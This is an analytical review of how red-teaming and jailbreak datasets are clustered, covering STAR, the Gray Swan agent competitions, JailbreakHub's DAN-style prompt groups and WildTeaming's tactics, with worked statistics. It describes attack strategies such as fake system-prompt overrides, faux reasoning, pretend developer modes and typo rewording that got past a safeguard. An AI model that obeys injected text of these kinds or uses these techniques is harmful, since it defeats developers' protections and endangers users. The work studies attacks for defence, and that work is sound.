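STAR's largest clusters match the topics its instructions targeted, including stereotypes, hate speech and medical topics. Looser instructions also produced an uneven spread. Anthropic's workers concentrated on malicious acts, explicit stories and crime, while many DEF CON contestants went after personal data and passwords. STAR concludes that open-ended instructions give no broader coverage than structured ones, and that structured instructions let the organiser decide where the attacks concentrate.

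The paper is inconsistent about whether STAR's attacks were also less clustered than those of the other efforts. The results section says they were, but the map's caption calls the clustering similar. The counts fit the caption better, as the three largest clusters hold 56% of the STAR conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. STAR also barely covered some areas, with seven conversations in the personal-data cluster and one in a cluster about maths. Its instructions seem to have changed which topics the red-teamers focused on without widening the range.

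Even that conclusion is tentative, because the three efforts also used different models and participants. The researchers acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of running a controlled experiment. A cleaner test would randomly assign people from one pool to loose or structured instructions and have them all attack the same model.

### What users flagged and red-teamers missed

The widest gap in the table is between the flagged conversations and red-teaming of any kind. The last three clusters (advice, image analysis and software, and "unable to respond") hold 49% of the flagged conversations but 0.9% of the red-team ones. According to *STAR*, this gap shows that red-teaming needs to cover more of the failures people meet in real use.

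Some of the gap exists because red-teamers couldn't have produced certain conversations. STAR's interface didn't let them upload documents, for example. Users may also flag an answer because it is useless, and the "unable to respond" cluster suggests that some did. Red-teamers looking for harmful output had no reason to collect such failures.

The map may also exaggerate the differences between collections. The embeddings covered the models' replies as well as the users' messages, and the collections came from different models. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style between the models, and between red-teamers and ordinary users, may have influenced the embeddings. Damianakis and Psounis found a strong effect of this kind when they clustered prompt-injection templates from several benchmarks. Each benchmark's characteristic wording kept its templates together, so two templates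 from different benchmarks that used exactly the same techniques shared a cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs.

### Clustering a projection

STAR's clusters have a further weakness because Ward clustering used the two UMAP coordinates instead of the Gecko embeddings. Any distortion in the map carries over into the clusters. The UMAP documentation page *Using UMAP for Clustering* calls clustering on UMAP output "somewhat controversial". UMAP doesn't fully preserve density, so a crowded patch on the map may be less crowded in the original space. It can also split a continuous group, which a clustering algorithm may then report as two.

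UMAP's documentation recommends using more neighbours for clustering than for visualisation, to reduce the risk of spurious clusters. Its example uses 30, double the default. It also recommends trying more than two dimensions. STAR used five neighbours and two dimensions. The team chose UMAP partly to allow comparison with Anthropic's 2022 map.

Ward clustering is also an awkward match for UMAP. The UMAP documentation's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls k-means a poor choice for UMAP output, because the groups on a map are not necessarily round. Ward has a similar preference for compact groups. The cost of merging clusters $A$ and $B$ is

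$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of items and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the centres. Suppose UMAP draws one kind of attack as a long band, and Ward has so far assembled it as two halves of 200 conversations each, with centres 2 units apart. Joining the halves costs 400. Adding an unrelated group of ten conversations whose centre is 4 units from one half costs only about 152, so Ward does that first. Both distances come from the map, so a false tear or a misplaced group can change which clusters merge.

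The UMAP documentation makes a good case for reducing dimensions before clustering, using images of handwritten digits. HDBSCAN assigned only 17% of the images to clusters when they had 50 dimensions. After UMAP reduced them to two dimensions, HDBSCAN assigned 99%, and the clusters matched the true digits with an ARI of 0.92. Red-team conversations lack the correct labels that made it possible to confirm this result.

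One could check STAR directly by clustering the Gecko embeddings themselves and counting how many conversations end up with different neighbours. The largest contrasts would probably remain. In the image and software cluster, 426 of the 438 conversations were flagged, and a small shift in the cluster's boundary wouldn't change that much. The division between similar themes, such as the separate clusters for racism and demographic hate, is less likely to hold.

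### The 2025 agent competition

The collections on STAR's map consist of conversations with chatbots. An AI agent can also use tools, so an attacker may try to make it take an action, such as deleting a calendar or buying something. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack such agents. The company Gray Swan AI ran it from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with sponsors including the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Nearly 2,000 participants attacked 22 models from eight companies, competing for $171,800 in prizes. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded.

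The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, simulated tools and a forbidden outcome. The outcomes fell into four categories: leaking confidential information, adopting a harmful objective, producing prohibited content and taking a prohibited action. In one scenario, an agent working as a medical clerk had to keep patients' records private. In another, an agent scored job applications, and the attacker was an underqualified applicant who wanted a high score.

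Participants typed direct attacks into the chat. For indirect attacks, they hid instructions in material the agent would read while doing its job, such as an applicant's CV. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. These rates are for models from early 2025 or earlier.

Zou and colleagues embedded the traces of all successful attacks with Qwen-32B, a general-purpose language model, and plotted them in two dimensions using UMAP. They coloured direct attacks blue and indirect ones red, using labels that came from the scenarios rather than the algorithm. Any separation between the colours partly reflects how the attacks were delivered, because indirect instructions arrive inside material such as search results or database records.

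The researchers then examined one behaviour, "Purchase item", and coloured its attacks by DBSCAN cluster. DBSCAN is a predecessor of HDBSCAN that uses a single density threshold for all the data. In the main text, they write that each sub-cluster corresponds to a unique attack strategy, but in the caption they write more cautiously that the clusters roughly correspond to broader strategies. They don't specify in the caption whether they ran DBSCAN on the original embeddings or on the map coordinates.

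Looking within one scenario is a sensible way to find techniques, because when every attack seeks the same purchase from the same agent, topic can't explain why some traces are closer together than others. But a zoomed view of one scenario is limited evidence, since the other 43 may not separate into groups as clearly.

### Strategies from reading, and missing failures

Zou and colleagues list three common strategies. In a system prompt override, the attacker formats text to look like instructions from the agent's developer, either adding an exception to one rule or replacing all the rules. They call this one of the most prevalent strategies and report successful versions against every model and in every scenario. Faux reasoning imitates the model's private reasoning, so that the model seems to have already considered and approved the request. The last strategy leads the agent to act as though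 a new session has begun or facts about the current session have changed.

These strategies probably came from reading the attacks. The paper presents them separately from the map and doesn't explain how they were derived. It gives no counts, so readers can't check how common each strategy was, and it doesn't match the strategies to the DBSCAN clusters, so the clustering provides no independent support for them. They are still useful descriptions of attacks that worked.

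The map also leaves out failed attacks, which were about 97% of all attempts, so a dense patch may represent an effective strategy or merely a popular one. If one strategy succeeds in 2,000 of 100,000 attempts (2%) and another in 900 of 3,000 (30%), the first makes the larger patch despite its lower success rate. Some prizes rewarded the total number of successful attacks, which made repetition more likely.

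The organisers used automatic judges, and when they checked a subset of submissions by hand, they found some successes that had satisfied the judges but not the intent of the task. In a scenario about making an agent speak French against its rules, one participant had it repeat a single word 100 times, using a word that exists in both French and English. Tricks like this could form their own clusters, which would reflect weaknesses in the judges.

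In a separate analysis, Zou and colleagues looked for attacks that worked across scenarios with little change. They embedded the successful single-message attacks with all-mpnet-base-v2 and found the 100 nearest neighbours of each. They linked a pair only if its cosine similarity exceeded 0.9 and the two attacks had different target behaviours. The second condition is an addition to ordinary threshold linking, and it makes links much more likely to reflect a shared template than a shared topic. One template broke Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, in 58% of the scenarios.

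The limit of 100 neighbours may hide some of these templates. If a participant submitted 150 near-copies of a prompt in one scenario, each copy's neighbour list could contain only other copies and omit similar attacks in other scenarios.

### Competition data from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes both successful and failed attacks from Gray Swan's next competition, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause the harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. Of all attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

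The researchers clustered descriptions of attack strategies rather than the attacks themselves. A language model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, producing more than 150,000 descriptions. The researchers embedded these and used k-means to form nearly 1,000 clusters. A model then named each cluster from ten random members, and a stronger model reduced the list to a small set. After checking by hand, the researchers settled on 27 strategies and assigned them to all the attempts, averaging four per attempt.

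Clustering descriptions should remove much of the topic's influence on the comparison, and it allows one attack to have several strategies. But the result depends heavily on the models that wrote and condensed the descriptions. A model, and then people, used judgement to reduce nearly 1,000 clusters to 27 strategies.

Because the researchers kept the failed attempts, they could calculate a success rate for each strategy. The highest rates were for fake reasoning (4.3%), telling the agent to stop thinking critically (4.1%), and offering rewards or threatening punishment (4.0%). These are only slightly above the overall rate of 3.2%. Some participants used the same strategy repeatedly, so a strategy's rate may partly reflect their skill or their choice of target. Dziemian and colleagues recognised this problem but saw no clear way to correct for it.

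They also searched for reusable templates by linking successful attacks with a cosine similarity above 0.8 and keeping groups that spanned at least three scenarios. This produced five groups. The largest contained 63 attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with a fake control panel, and it worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Four of the groups, including the largest, each came from a single participant, so those templates worked across scenarios but aren't known to have worked for anyone else. Nine people contributed to the fifth group.

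Other researchers can't easily repeat this clustering. The public release contains only 95 attacks, all of which worked on a Qwen model but not on any closed model. The full data went to the UK AI Security Institute and to CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes plans to use the data to improve the centre's security measurements.

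Damianakis and Psounis studied an earlier competition, LLMail-Inject, in which people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant protected by several defences. They left it out of their clustering and had a language model label the techniques in 4,000 randomly chosen attack templates. Text imitating a trusted source, such as a fake system message, appeared in 76% of the competition templates and 35% of those from benchmarks. Disguised or encoded text appeared in 69% and 5% respectively, and fictional scenarios and role-play in 4% and 14%. A clustering of benchmark attacks alone would therefore include far less of the disguise that people use against a live defence.

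Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, an account by one of the organisers, describes another 2026 competition, in which 22 teams each built an attacking agent and a defending agent on the same open model. The organisers grouped 1,433 winning attacks into ten clusters, but the account doesn't name the embedding model or the algorithm. Four of the clusters, containing 46% of the attacks, each had wins in several scenarios. One of these four consisted of claims that somebody had already approved the request, which worked on an agent that handled expenses and on another that ordered industrial supplies. The other six clusters were each concentrated in a single scenario.

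Lambda also compared successful attacks with failed ones and found that about 9% of the successful attacks had a nearly identical failed counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.95. Some pairs differed only by a word or a piece of formatting. The two attacks in such a pair would sit almost on top of each other on a map, so even a map that included every failed attack couldn't show why one version worked and the other didn't.

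## Prompts from online communities: JailbreakHub

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Gray Swan all asked people to attack a model, but chatbot users also write many jailbreaks on their own initiative, post them online and rework each other's versions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (*Do Anything Now*, 2023) collected prompts from online communities with a system they call JailbreakHub, and extended the study in 2024. The extended collection holds 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, of which 1,405 (9.3%) are jailbreaks.

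A shared jailbreak can usually be reused by pasting it in and adding a new question, so most of its text is technique and the user supplies the topic later. This makes the collection a useful complement to Anthropic's transcripts, which covered many topics but contained no role-play attacks. The researchers compared the prompts both by embedding and by edit distance, and the results differed.

### How the researchers found the jailbreaks

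The prompts came from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six servers on the chat platform Discord, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. The researchers mostly counted a prompt as a jailbreak if a user had called it one. On Reddit and Discord they looked for tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", and they took every prompt from a forum and a website devoted to jailbreaks. On FlowGPT, the largest source, they relied on users' tags, and on another site they searched for the word "jailbreak". They picked out jailbreaks by hand only in the two datasets.

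As a check, three people labelled a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 regular prompts. Their agreement was very high (Fleiss's kappa of 0.925), though this measures only their agreement with one another, not with the users' tags. Anthropic's reviewers agreed far less, but they had the harder task of judging whether an attack had succeeded.

JailbreakHub is not dominated by a small group of authors, as Anthropic's collection is. Of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks, 632 posted only one. Another 28 posted them over more than 100 days and averaged nine each, for a total of about 250 prompts, or 18% of the jailbreaks. A large group of similar prompts is therefore less likely to reflect one person's habits, but it can still grow because people copy a popular text. The study's total is the sum of the counts for its 14 sources, which suggests that a text posted in two of them is counted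 twice.

### The embedding map

Shen and colleagues embedded the prompts with all-MiniLM-L12-v2, a small general sentence encoder, and plotted them with UMAP. Most jailbreak prompts were near regular prompts rather than in a separate region. The researchers read the nearby regular prompts and found that many were requests for ChatGPT to play a character.

This is to be expected from an encoder that places text by meaning. In the bookshop example, one customer asks the chatbot to play a librarian who recommends children's books, and another asks for one who reads out the novel's last chapter. Both prompts are mainly about being a librarian, and the difference that matters to the shop may take up only a few words.

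One cluster of jailbreaks did separate from the other prompts. Its prompts opened with distinctive text to set ChatGPT's behaviour, and they also formed a group in the edit-distance analysis.

How close the other jailbreaks are to regular prompts depends partly on which regular prompts the researchers used. About 89% of the regular prompts came from two websites where people share prompts worth reusing, and "act as a travel guide" is a typical example. Ordinary chat logs contain more plain questions, so jailbreaks might look more distinct against them. *TERM* has the same problem with its choice of harmless inputs.

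Shen and colleagues also mapped the jailbreaks month by month in the first version of the study. January's jailbreaks covered a wider area than later ones, and the researchers suggest that attackers explored at first and then settled on what worked. They may be right, but the area on a UMAP map is weak evidence for this, partly because it depends on how many prompts people posted that month.

### Edit distance

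To separate the jailbreaks from one another, the researchers switched from comparing meaning to comparing spelling. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For example, the distance between "baker" and "barber" is 2, because you change the k to an r and insert a b.

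A program finds the distance by building up from the beginnings of the two texts. If $D(i,j)$ is the distance between the first $i$ characters of text $a$ and the first $j$ characters of text $b$, then

$$D(i,j)=\min\{D(i-1,j)+1,\ \ D(i,j-1)+1,\ \ D(i-1,j-1)+[a_i\neq b_j]\}$$

The three options are deleting a character, inserting one, and matching or substituting one. The last term is 0 when the characters match and 1 when they don't. A common way to turn the distance into a similarity is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1. "Baker" and "barber" then have a similarity of about 0.67.

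The requests "Play a librarian and read me the last chapter" and "Play a librarian and read me the soup recipe" differ only in their last two words. The first is 45 characters long, and at most 12 character edits turn it into the second, so their edit similarity is at least 0.73. A third request might set up the same librarian game in entirely different words. An embedding model would probably place it near the first two, but its edit similarity to them would be low.

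A difference in length also limits similarity, because turning a short text into a long one takes at least as many insertions as the difference in their lengths. With the conversion above, a text less than half as long as another can't reach a similarity of 0.5 with it, even if the longer text contains the shorter one word for word.

Edit distance is also slow on large collections. The computation for each pair grows with the product of the two lengths, and these jailbreaks average 555 tokens, which is over the input limit of some embedding models. JailbreakHub has just under a million pairs of jailbreaks, and the corpus that Damianakis and Psounis merged would have about 99 billion pairs.

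### From distances to groups

Shen and colleagues built a graph of the jailbreaks, linking two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5. They chose this threshold after examining the distribution of similarity over all pairs. It kept 0.457% of the possible links, or about 4,500, so each prompt was linked to six or seven others on average.

To avoid the stray links that can join unrelated groups in simple threshold linking, the researchers used community detection, a family of methods for finding densely linked parts of a graph. ("Community" here means a group of prompts, not of people.) Many of these methods look for a grouping with high modularity, which compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

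$$Q=\sum_c\left[\frac{L_c}{m}-\left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the graph, $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, and $d_c$ is the sum of its members' link counts. If links have different weights, the formula uses total weights instead of counts.

Suppose prompts A, B and C all link to one another, D, E and F do the same, and one more link joins C to D, for a total of seven links. If each triple is its own group, it has 3 internal links and a $d_c$ of 7, so it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², or about 0.18, and the total is 0.36. If all six prompts form a single group, the total is 1 − 1 = 0. Threshold linking would merge the two triples because of the link between C and D, but modularity is higher when they are kept apart.

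The researchers used the Louvain algorithm to search for a good grouping, because checking every possible one would take far too long. The algorithm starts with each prompt in its own group and moves prompts one at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises modularity most. When no move raises modularity any further, it treats each group as a single point and repeats the process, so that whole groups can merge.

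Louvain found 131 groups with a modularity of 0.851, the highest of the four algorithms the researchers compared. This score is less impressive than it sounds, because a threshold that drops more than 99% of pairs tends to break a graph into many separate pieces, and any graph made of ten equal groups with no links between them scores 0.9. High modularity means that few links cross between groups, but the prompts in a group may still use different techniques.

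Some jailbreaks probably belong to no group. The first version of the study found 74 groups among 666 jailbreaks. The eight largest groups held 196 prompts, and the smallest of those eight had nine. If the other 66 groups held all 470 remaining prompts, they would average about seven prompts each with none above nine, which would be strangely even. More likely, many prompts had no link above the threshold and were not counted in the 74 groups.

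### The eleven largest groups

The researchers named the large groups by hand. They computed keywords for each group, read its prompts, and examined the most central one, marking the phrases that recurred most often in the rest of the group. The table gives the eight groups and their sizes as of the first version. Closeness, as usually defined, is 1 when every prompt in a group links directly to every other.

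| Group | What its prompts do | Prompts | Mean length (tokens) | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Have ChatGPT play DAN ("do anything now"), a character with no rules | 43 | 415 | 0.710 |
| Advanced | Combine several techniques, including a pretend developer mode | 35 | 923 | 0.929 |
| Start Prompt | Set ChatGPT's behaviour with a distinctive opening text | 32 | 1,043 | 0.858 |
| Toxic | Demand profanity in every sentence | 23 | 426 | 0.725 |
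| Opposite | Ask for a normal answer and a second one that contradicts it | 19 | 443 | 0.720 |
| Anarchy | Have ChatGPT play an amoral character | 18 | 463 | 0.683 |
| Guidelines | Cancel the developer's instructions and supply new ones | 17 | 288 | 0.590 |
| Virtualization | Describe a fictional world and place other techniques inside it | 9 | 850 | 0.975 |

The extended study has eleven large groups. The new ones are "Exception", whose prompts claim that the usual ethical rules don't apply to the conversation; "Narrative", whose prompts require answers in the style of a story; and "Fictional".

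The groups resemble lineages, each made up of a text and the copies and adaptations people made from it, more than techniques, although Shen and colleagues describe them by strategy. DAN is among the keywords for Basic, Start Prompt and Virtualization, and a character with a similar name is among those for Opposite. Toxic and Anarchy also have ChatGPT play a character without morals. Someone sorting these prompts by technique could reasonably put most of them in one role-play family. Edit distance separates them because their wording, and sometimes their length, differs. A typical Basic prompt is less than half as long as a typical Advanced one, so the two could hardly be linked directly.

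The Advanced prompts in JailbreakHub combine a command to ignore earlier instructions, a claim of special privileges, a false story about what ChatGPT doesn't know, and an order to invent an answer if necessary. They form one group because people passed these elements on together.

The closeness figures fit this reading. The nine Virtualization prompts score 0.975, so they must be versions of nearly the same text. The Guidelines prompts, at 0.590, are more loosely related.

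A lineage can still have characteristic effects. Google's automatic toxicity scorer rated more than 22% of replies to prompts from the Toxic lineage as toxic, compared with 0.01% for the Basic lineage. Some prompts also introduce a topic of their own. ChatGPT answered a plain request for political campaign emails but declined the same request after a prompt from the Exception lineage, because that prompt had given it a sexual role that didn't include campaign work.

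### How the texts spread

Edit distance works well for tracing where a text spread. The earliest Basic prompt in the collection appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Prompts generally started on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared.

Anarchy spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. This may be because users commenting on Discord asked others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection.

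From September 2023, however, websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks, and the Exception and Narrative groups appeared only on FlowGPT. Shen and colleagues think users had begun to package jailbreaks with a model as a kind of service, and that the older communities helped promote them.

These dates show when a text first appeared in one of the 14 sources, not when somebody wrote it. The sources also cover different periods. JailbreakChat, one of the websites, stopped updating in May 2023, so it can't include prompts that spread later.

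An embedding map would be a poor tool for tracing which jailbreak prompts were adapted from others. It would place an adapted copy near its original, but it might place an unrelated role-play prompt just as near. Edit distance would miss the connection if someone translated a jailbreak or rewrote it from scratch.

### Whether prompts from large groups work better

In the first version of the study, the researchers focused on the largest groups, partly because they expected widely shared prompts to be more effective. In the extended version, they also tested prompts from outside those groups.

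The researchers used GPT-4 to write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects restricted by OpenAI's usage policy, such as fraud, malware and legal advice. They chose five prompts from each of the eleven groups: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random. They asked each model every question five times with each of these 55 prompts, for a total of 107,250 attempts per model. They then repeated the test on GPT-3.5 with 129 prompts drawn at random from the smaller groups.

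The researchers used another language model, ChatGLM, to classify whether each reply answered the question. Its labels matched their own on about 90% of a sample of 400 replies. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, from 0 to 1, in which the target model gave the harmful answer.

| Results on GPT-3.5 | Eleven largest groups | Smaller groups |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts tested | 55 | 129 |
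| Mean ASR, March 2023 model | 0.685 | 0.644 |
| Prompts with ASR above 0.95, March model | 15 (27%) | 16 (12%) |
| Prompts with ASR above 0.80, March model | 37 (67%) | 50 (39%) |
| Mean ASR, June 2023 model | 0.671 | 0.614 |
| Mean ASR, November 2023 model | 0.103 | 0.162 |
| Best prompt's ASR, November model | 0.477 | 0.867 |

On the March model, the two means are close. (The study's figures for the 13 subjects average 0.624 for the smaller groups rather than 0.644, but the gap is modest either way.) But a prompt from a large group was about twice as likely to have an ASR above 0.95, so group size had some relation to how well a prompt worked.

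It was still a bad guide to where the most effective prompts were, because so many prompts lie outside the large groups. Suppose the large groups held 30% of the full collection, about their share in the first version, and untested prompts performed like the tested ones. The large groups would then contain about 115 prompts with an ASR above 0.95, and the rest of the collection about 120. Someone who read only the large groups would miss about half of the most effective jailbreaks. The estimate also assumes that prompts without close relatives, which the sample from the smaller groups may not have included, perform like those in small groups.

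The overall means include subjects on which GPT-3.5 often answered without a jailbreak. It answered 41% of all plain questions and nearly all of those on political lobbying. Six subjects, including malware, fraud and hate speech, had success rates below 0.15 for plain questions, with a mean of 0.09. On those six, prompts from the large groups averaged 0.60 and the others 0.55. This comparison is much the same as the overall one, but it is a fairer measure of what the jailbreaks added.

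By November, success had fallen sharply for both sets, but prompts from the smaller groups now did better on average than the other set, and three of them still had an ASR above 0.80. Plain questions succeeded as often as before, with an ASR of 0.416, and now worked better than the famous jailbreaks.

The model seemed to be reacting to the jailbreak texts themselves, because it refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with a jailbreak prompt that no longer worked. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and they found that slight rewording weakened it. Random typos in 5% of the words raised the mean ASR for the large groups from 0.103 to 0.388. If the safeguard recognised familiar wording, it would have blocked the most copied prompts most often, which would explain why obscure prompts became more successful than them. This explanation is a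 good guess, but OpenAI hadn't confirmed it.

These figures are all for models from 2023. *PrompTrend* (2025), which collected jailbreaks from similar communities, reports success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. It used different tests, so it is uncertain how far success rates have fallen.

### Later work with the collection

Researchers have since used JailbreakHub mainly to train and test detectors, and this work has also produced some evidence about the embedding map. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) combined JailbreakHub's prompts with 78 other jailbreaks and trained several programs to tell jailbreaks from regular prompts. They scored each program by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random jailbreak above a random regular prompt.

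Classifiers that used embeddings from BERT, an older language model, reached an AUC of about 0.91, while the best classifiers based on word counts reached 0.987. When the researchers trained BERT itself on the task, it reached 0.997 and caught 98% of jailbreaks. General-purpose embeddings therefore understate differences that are plain in the vocabulary, so two prompts can be close together on the map and still be easy to tell apart by their wording. For example, jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines, which are less relevant to ordinary role-play prompts.

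These scores are probably inflated. The researchers split the prompts into training and test sets at random, and because the collection is full of adapted copies, versions of the same text will often end up in both sets. A detector can then score well by recognising texts that closely resemble ones it was trained on.

Hawkins and colleagues also ran a harder test in which they trained the detector on all but one type of jailbreak and tested it on that type. It caught 96% of the role-play prompts and 92% of those that made an ethical appeal, the type least like the rest. But most of the type labels came from another program that was just over 80% accurate, and many jailbreaks use several techniques at once, so prompts very similar to the test prompts could easily have remained in the training data under another label.

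*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), a study that detects jailbreaks from a model's internal activations, has a similar weakness. The jailbreaks in its training data and 100 jailbreaks in its test set come from the same collection, In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts, which appears to be JailbreakHub's. The paper describes the two sets as distinct, but even without exact duplicates, they could contain reworded versions of the same prompt. Researchers could assign each edit-distance group entirely to training or testing, so that close variants of a text never end up in both sets.

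## Chat logs: WildTeaming's 5,688 clusters of tactics

JailbreakHub holds prompts that people chose to share. Public chat logs also contain attempts that people never shared. Jiang, Rao and colleagues searched two such logs for jailbreak techniques, which they call tactics, and reported 5,688 clusters of them in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). Dziemian and colleagues settled on 27 strategies, and Shen and colleagues named eleven large groups. The numbers differ partly because the teams had different amounts of data and partly because they counted different things.

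### From chat logs to tactics

The logs were LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, a collection of about 570,000 conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers took the single-turn conversations (one prompt and one reply) in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the reply. They accepted a flag on the reply alone because the tool sometimes misses subtly worded prompts.

They then gave each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a small model with light safety training, and kept the prompt if Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged the new reply harmful. This was meant to remove undisguised harmful requests, which even a model with light safety training should mostly refuse. It left 16,854 prompts, about 1% of the two logs.

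The filter keeps some blunt requests because a weak model answers those too. It drops jailbreaks that failed on Tulu2-7B, even if they had worked on the original chatbot. The best-disguised attacks may never have triggered a flag, and attacks spread over several turns are missing altogether.

Next, the researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined an initial list of 35 tactics. These include giving the model a personality that favours a harmful answer, supplying the first words of its reply, and replacing incriminating words with code words. Others are things any user might do, such as asking politely or requesting plenty of dialogue. Nobody had asked these users to attack a model, and some probably just wanted an explicit story.

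For each prompt, GPT-4 then wrote a plain version of the underlying request. It compared this with the original and listed every tactic the user had added, with a quotation and a reason for each. It could choose tactics from the starting list or propose new ones, each with a one-sentence definition. Both versions ask for the same thing, so comparing them directs attention to technique.

This produced 105,438 tactic mentions, or 6.26 per prompt. GPT-4's instructions may have inflated that number by presenting every prompt as a jailbreak and calling for an exhaustive list, though they also included a warning against inventing irrelevant strategies. GPT-4 found an average of 1.77 tactics per prompt even in a sample of Anthropic's red-team data, which consists largely of plain requests.

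### Why the researchers clustered definitions

Many of the 105,438 mentions describe the same tactic, so the researchers had to merge them. They could have embedded the prompts, GPT-4's names for the tactics, or the definitions.

Suppose a bookshop customer tells the chatbot to play a librarian, speak only in rhyme and reveal the end of the novel. An embedding of the whole prompt is a single vector, so it can't be near both the other role-play prompts and the other rhyming prompts unless those are near each other. Tactic names are short and somewhat arbitrary, and GPT-4 might call the role-play "character cover" in this prompt and "librarian gambit" in the next. A definition such as "giving the model a role in which the forbidden answer seems natural" describes one tactic and doesn't need to mention books, much like the strategy descriptions that Dziemian and colleagues clustered.

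Jiang and colleagues embedded the tactics' definitions because they had seen tactics with drastically different names mean the same thing. They used Nomic Embed, a general text-embedding model, and merged the definitions at a clustering threshold of 0.75. They don't specify the linking rule, which can matter as much as the threshold.

The definitions still include some of the prompt's topic. In one published cluster about euphemism, three of the five sample definitions mention sexual or explicit content. The same kind of euphemism in a request about weapons might therefore end up in a different cluster.

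### Common tactics and the long tail

Fictitious scenarios come first in the main list of common tactics, at 15.5%. They are followed by giving the model a personality (8.8%), insisting that it comply (8.2%), supplying the opening of its reply (8.0%) and adding irrelevant details as a distraction (7.0%). The list's 15 tactics add up to 77.2%.

A pie chart in the appendix shows something very different. Its largest clusters are "specific detailed instructions" at 5.9% and "fictional justifications" at 5.3%, and no other cluster is above 2%. The top 20 add up to only 26.4%, which the researchers present as a sign of how diverse the tactics are.

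The two sets of shares can't both describe the same mentions sorted into the same clusters, because 15 clusters would then hold more mentions than the top 20. The names in the first list closely match the 35 starting tactics, so that list may group the mentions under those tactics, while the pie chart may show the clusters found by embedding. The researchers don't explain the difference.

The average size of the less common clusters depends on how many mentions the top tactics account for. If 15 tactics account for 77.2% of the mentions, the other 5,673 clusters average about four mentions each. If the top 20 account for only 26.4%, the rest average about 14. A cluster with four mentions could easily come from one person trying variations of the same prompt.

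The tail does contain some tactics that the researchers hadn't seen systematically documented before. Users put a content warning in front of the harmful material, disguised the request as humour, or falsely claimed that the people affected had consented. Other tactics presented as new are harder to distinguish from those on the starting list. The example for "shielding responsibility" places the request in a hypothetical world without privacy laws, which most people would call a fictional scenario.

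### Testing the claim of diversity

Jiang and colleagues ran the same procedure on other collections and concluded that the chat logs contain the richest set of tactics. They compared the logs with 666 jailbreaks from the first version of JailbreakHub, which they label DAN, and with the jailbreak templates in the TrustLLM benchmark. They also compared them with attacks written with PAIR, TAP and PAP, three methods that use language models to rewrite harmful requests, and with three samples of safety-training data, including Anthropic's.

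The raw counts are higher for the logs because the logs supplied far more prompts, and more data usually means more clusters. In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, for example, a run with more successful attacks gave 24 clusters of requests instead of 14, and the paper attributes the increase to the larger volume.

Dividing clusters by prompts creates the opposite bias. Later prompts increasingly repeat tactics from earlier ones, so the ratio tends to fall as a collection grows. The logs have 0.34 clusters per prompt and the DAN set has 0.77, but this doesn't prove that the DAN set is more varied.

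Ecologists have the same problem when they compare the number of species in a large and a small sample. Their solution, rarefaction, is to calculate how many species the large sample would contain if it were cut down at random to the size of the small one. For a collection of $N$ prompts, of which $N_i$ contain a tactic from cluster $i$, the expected number of clusters in a random sample of $n$ prompts is

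$$E[S_n]=\sum_i\left[1-\frac{\binom{N-N_i}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}\right]$$

The fraction is the probability that a sample contains nothing from cluster $i$, so one minus the fraction is the probability that the cluster appears. The sum adds up these probabilities.

Suppose the bookshop's log has ten attacks with one tactic each: six use role-play, two use crossword clues, one uses rhyme and one uses a fake notice from the manager. The café's log has three attacks, each with a different tactic. The bookshop's log has more tactics, four against three. But in a random sample of three bookshop attacks, role-play appears with probability 0.97, crossword clues with 0.53, and rhyme and the fake notice with 0.30 each. These probabilities add up to an expected 2.1 tactics, compared with the café's three, so the café's log is more varied at equal size.

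An exact calculation for WildTeaming requires the number of prompts in each cluster, but we can calculate a minimum from the published totals. New clusters appear more slowly as a sample grows, so a random fraction of the prompts must contain, on average, at least the same fraction of the clusters. A random sample of 500 log prompts would therefore contain an average of at least 500 × 5,688/16,854, or about 169 clusters. The last column below gives this minimum for each of the other collections.

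| Collection | Prompts | Clusters | Clusters per prompt | Minimum for the logs at that size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both chat logs | 16,854 | 5,688 | 0.34 | |
| DAN (JailbreakHub) | 666 | 510 | 0.77 | 225 |
| TrustLLM templates | 1,400 | 280 | 0.20 | 472 |
| PAIR attacks | 400 | 162 | 0.41 | 135 |
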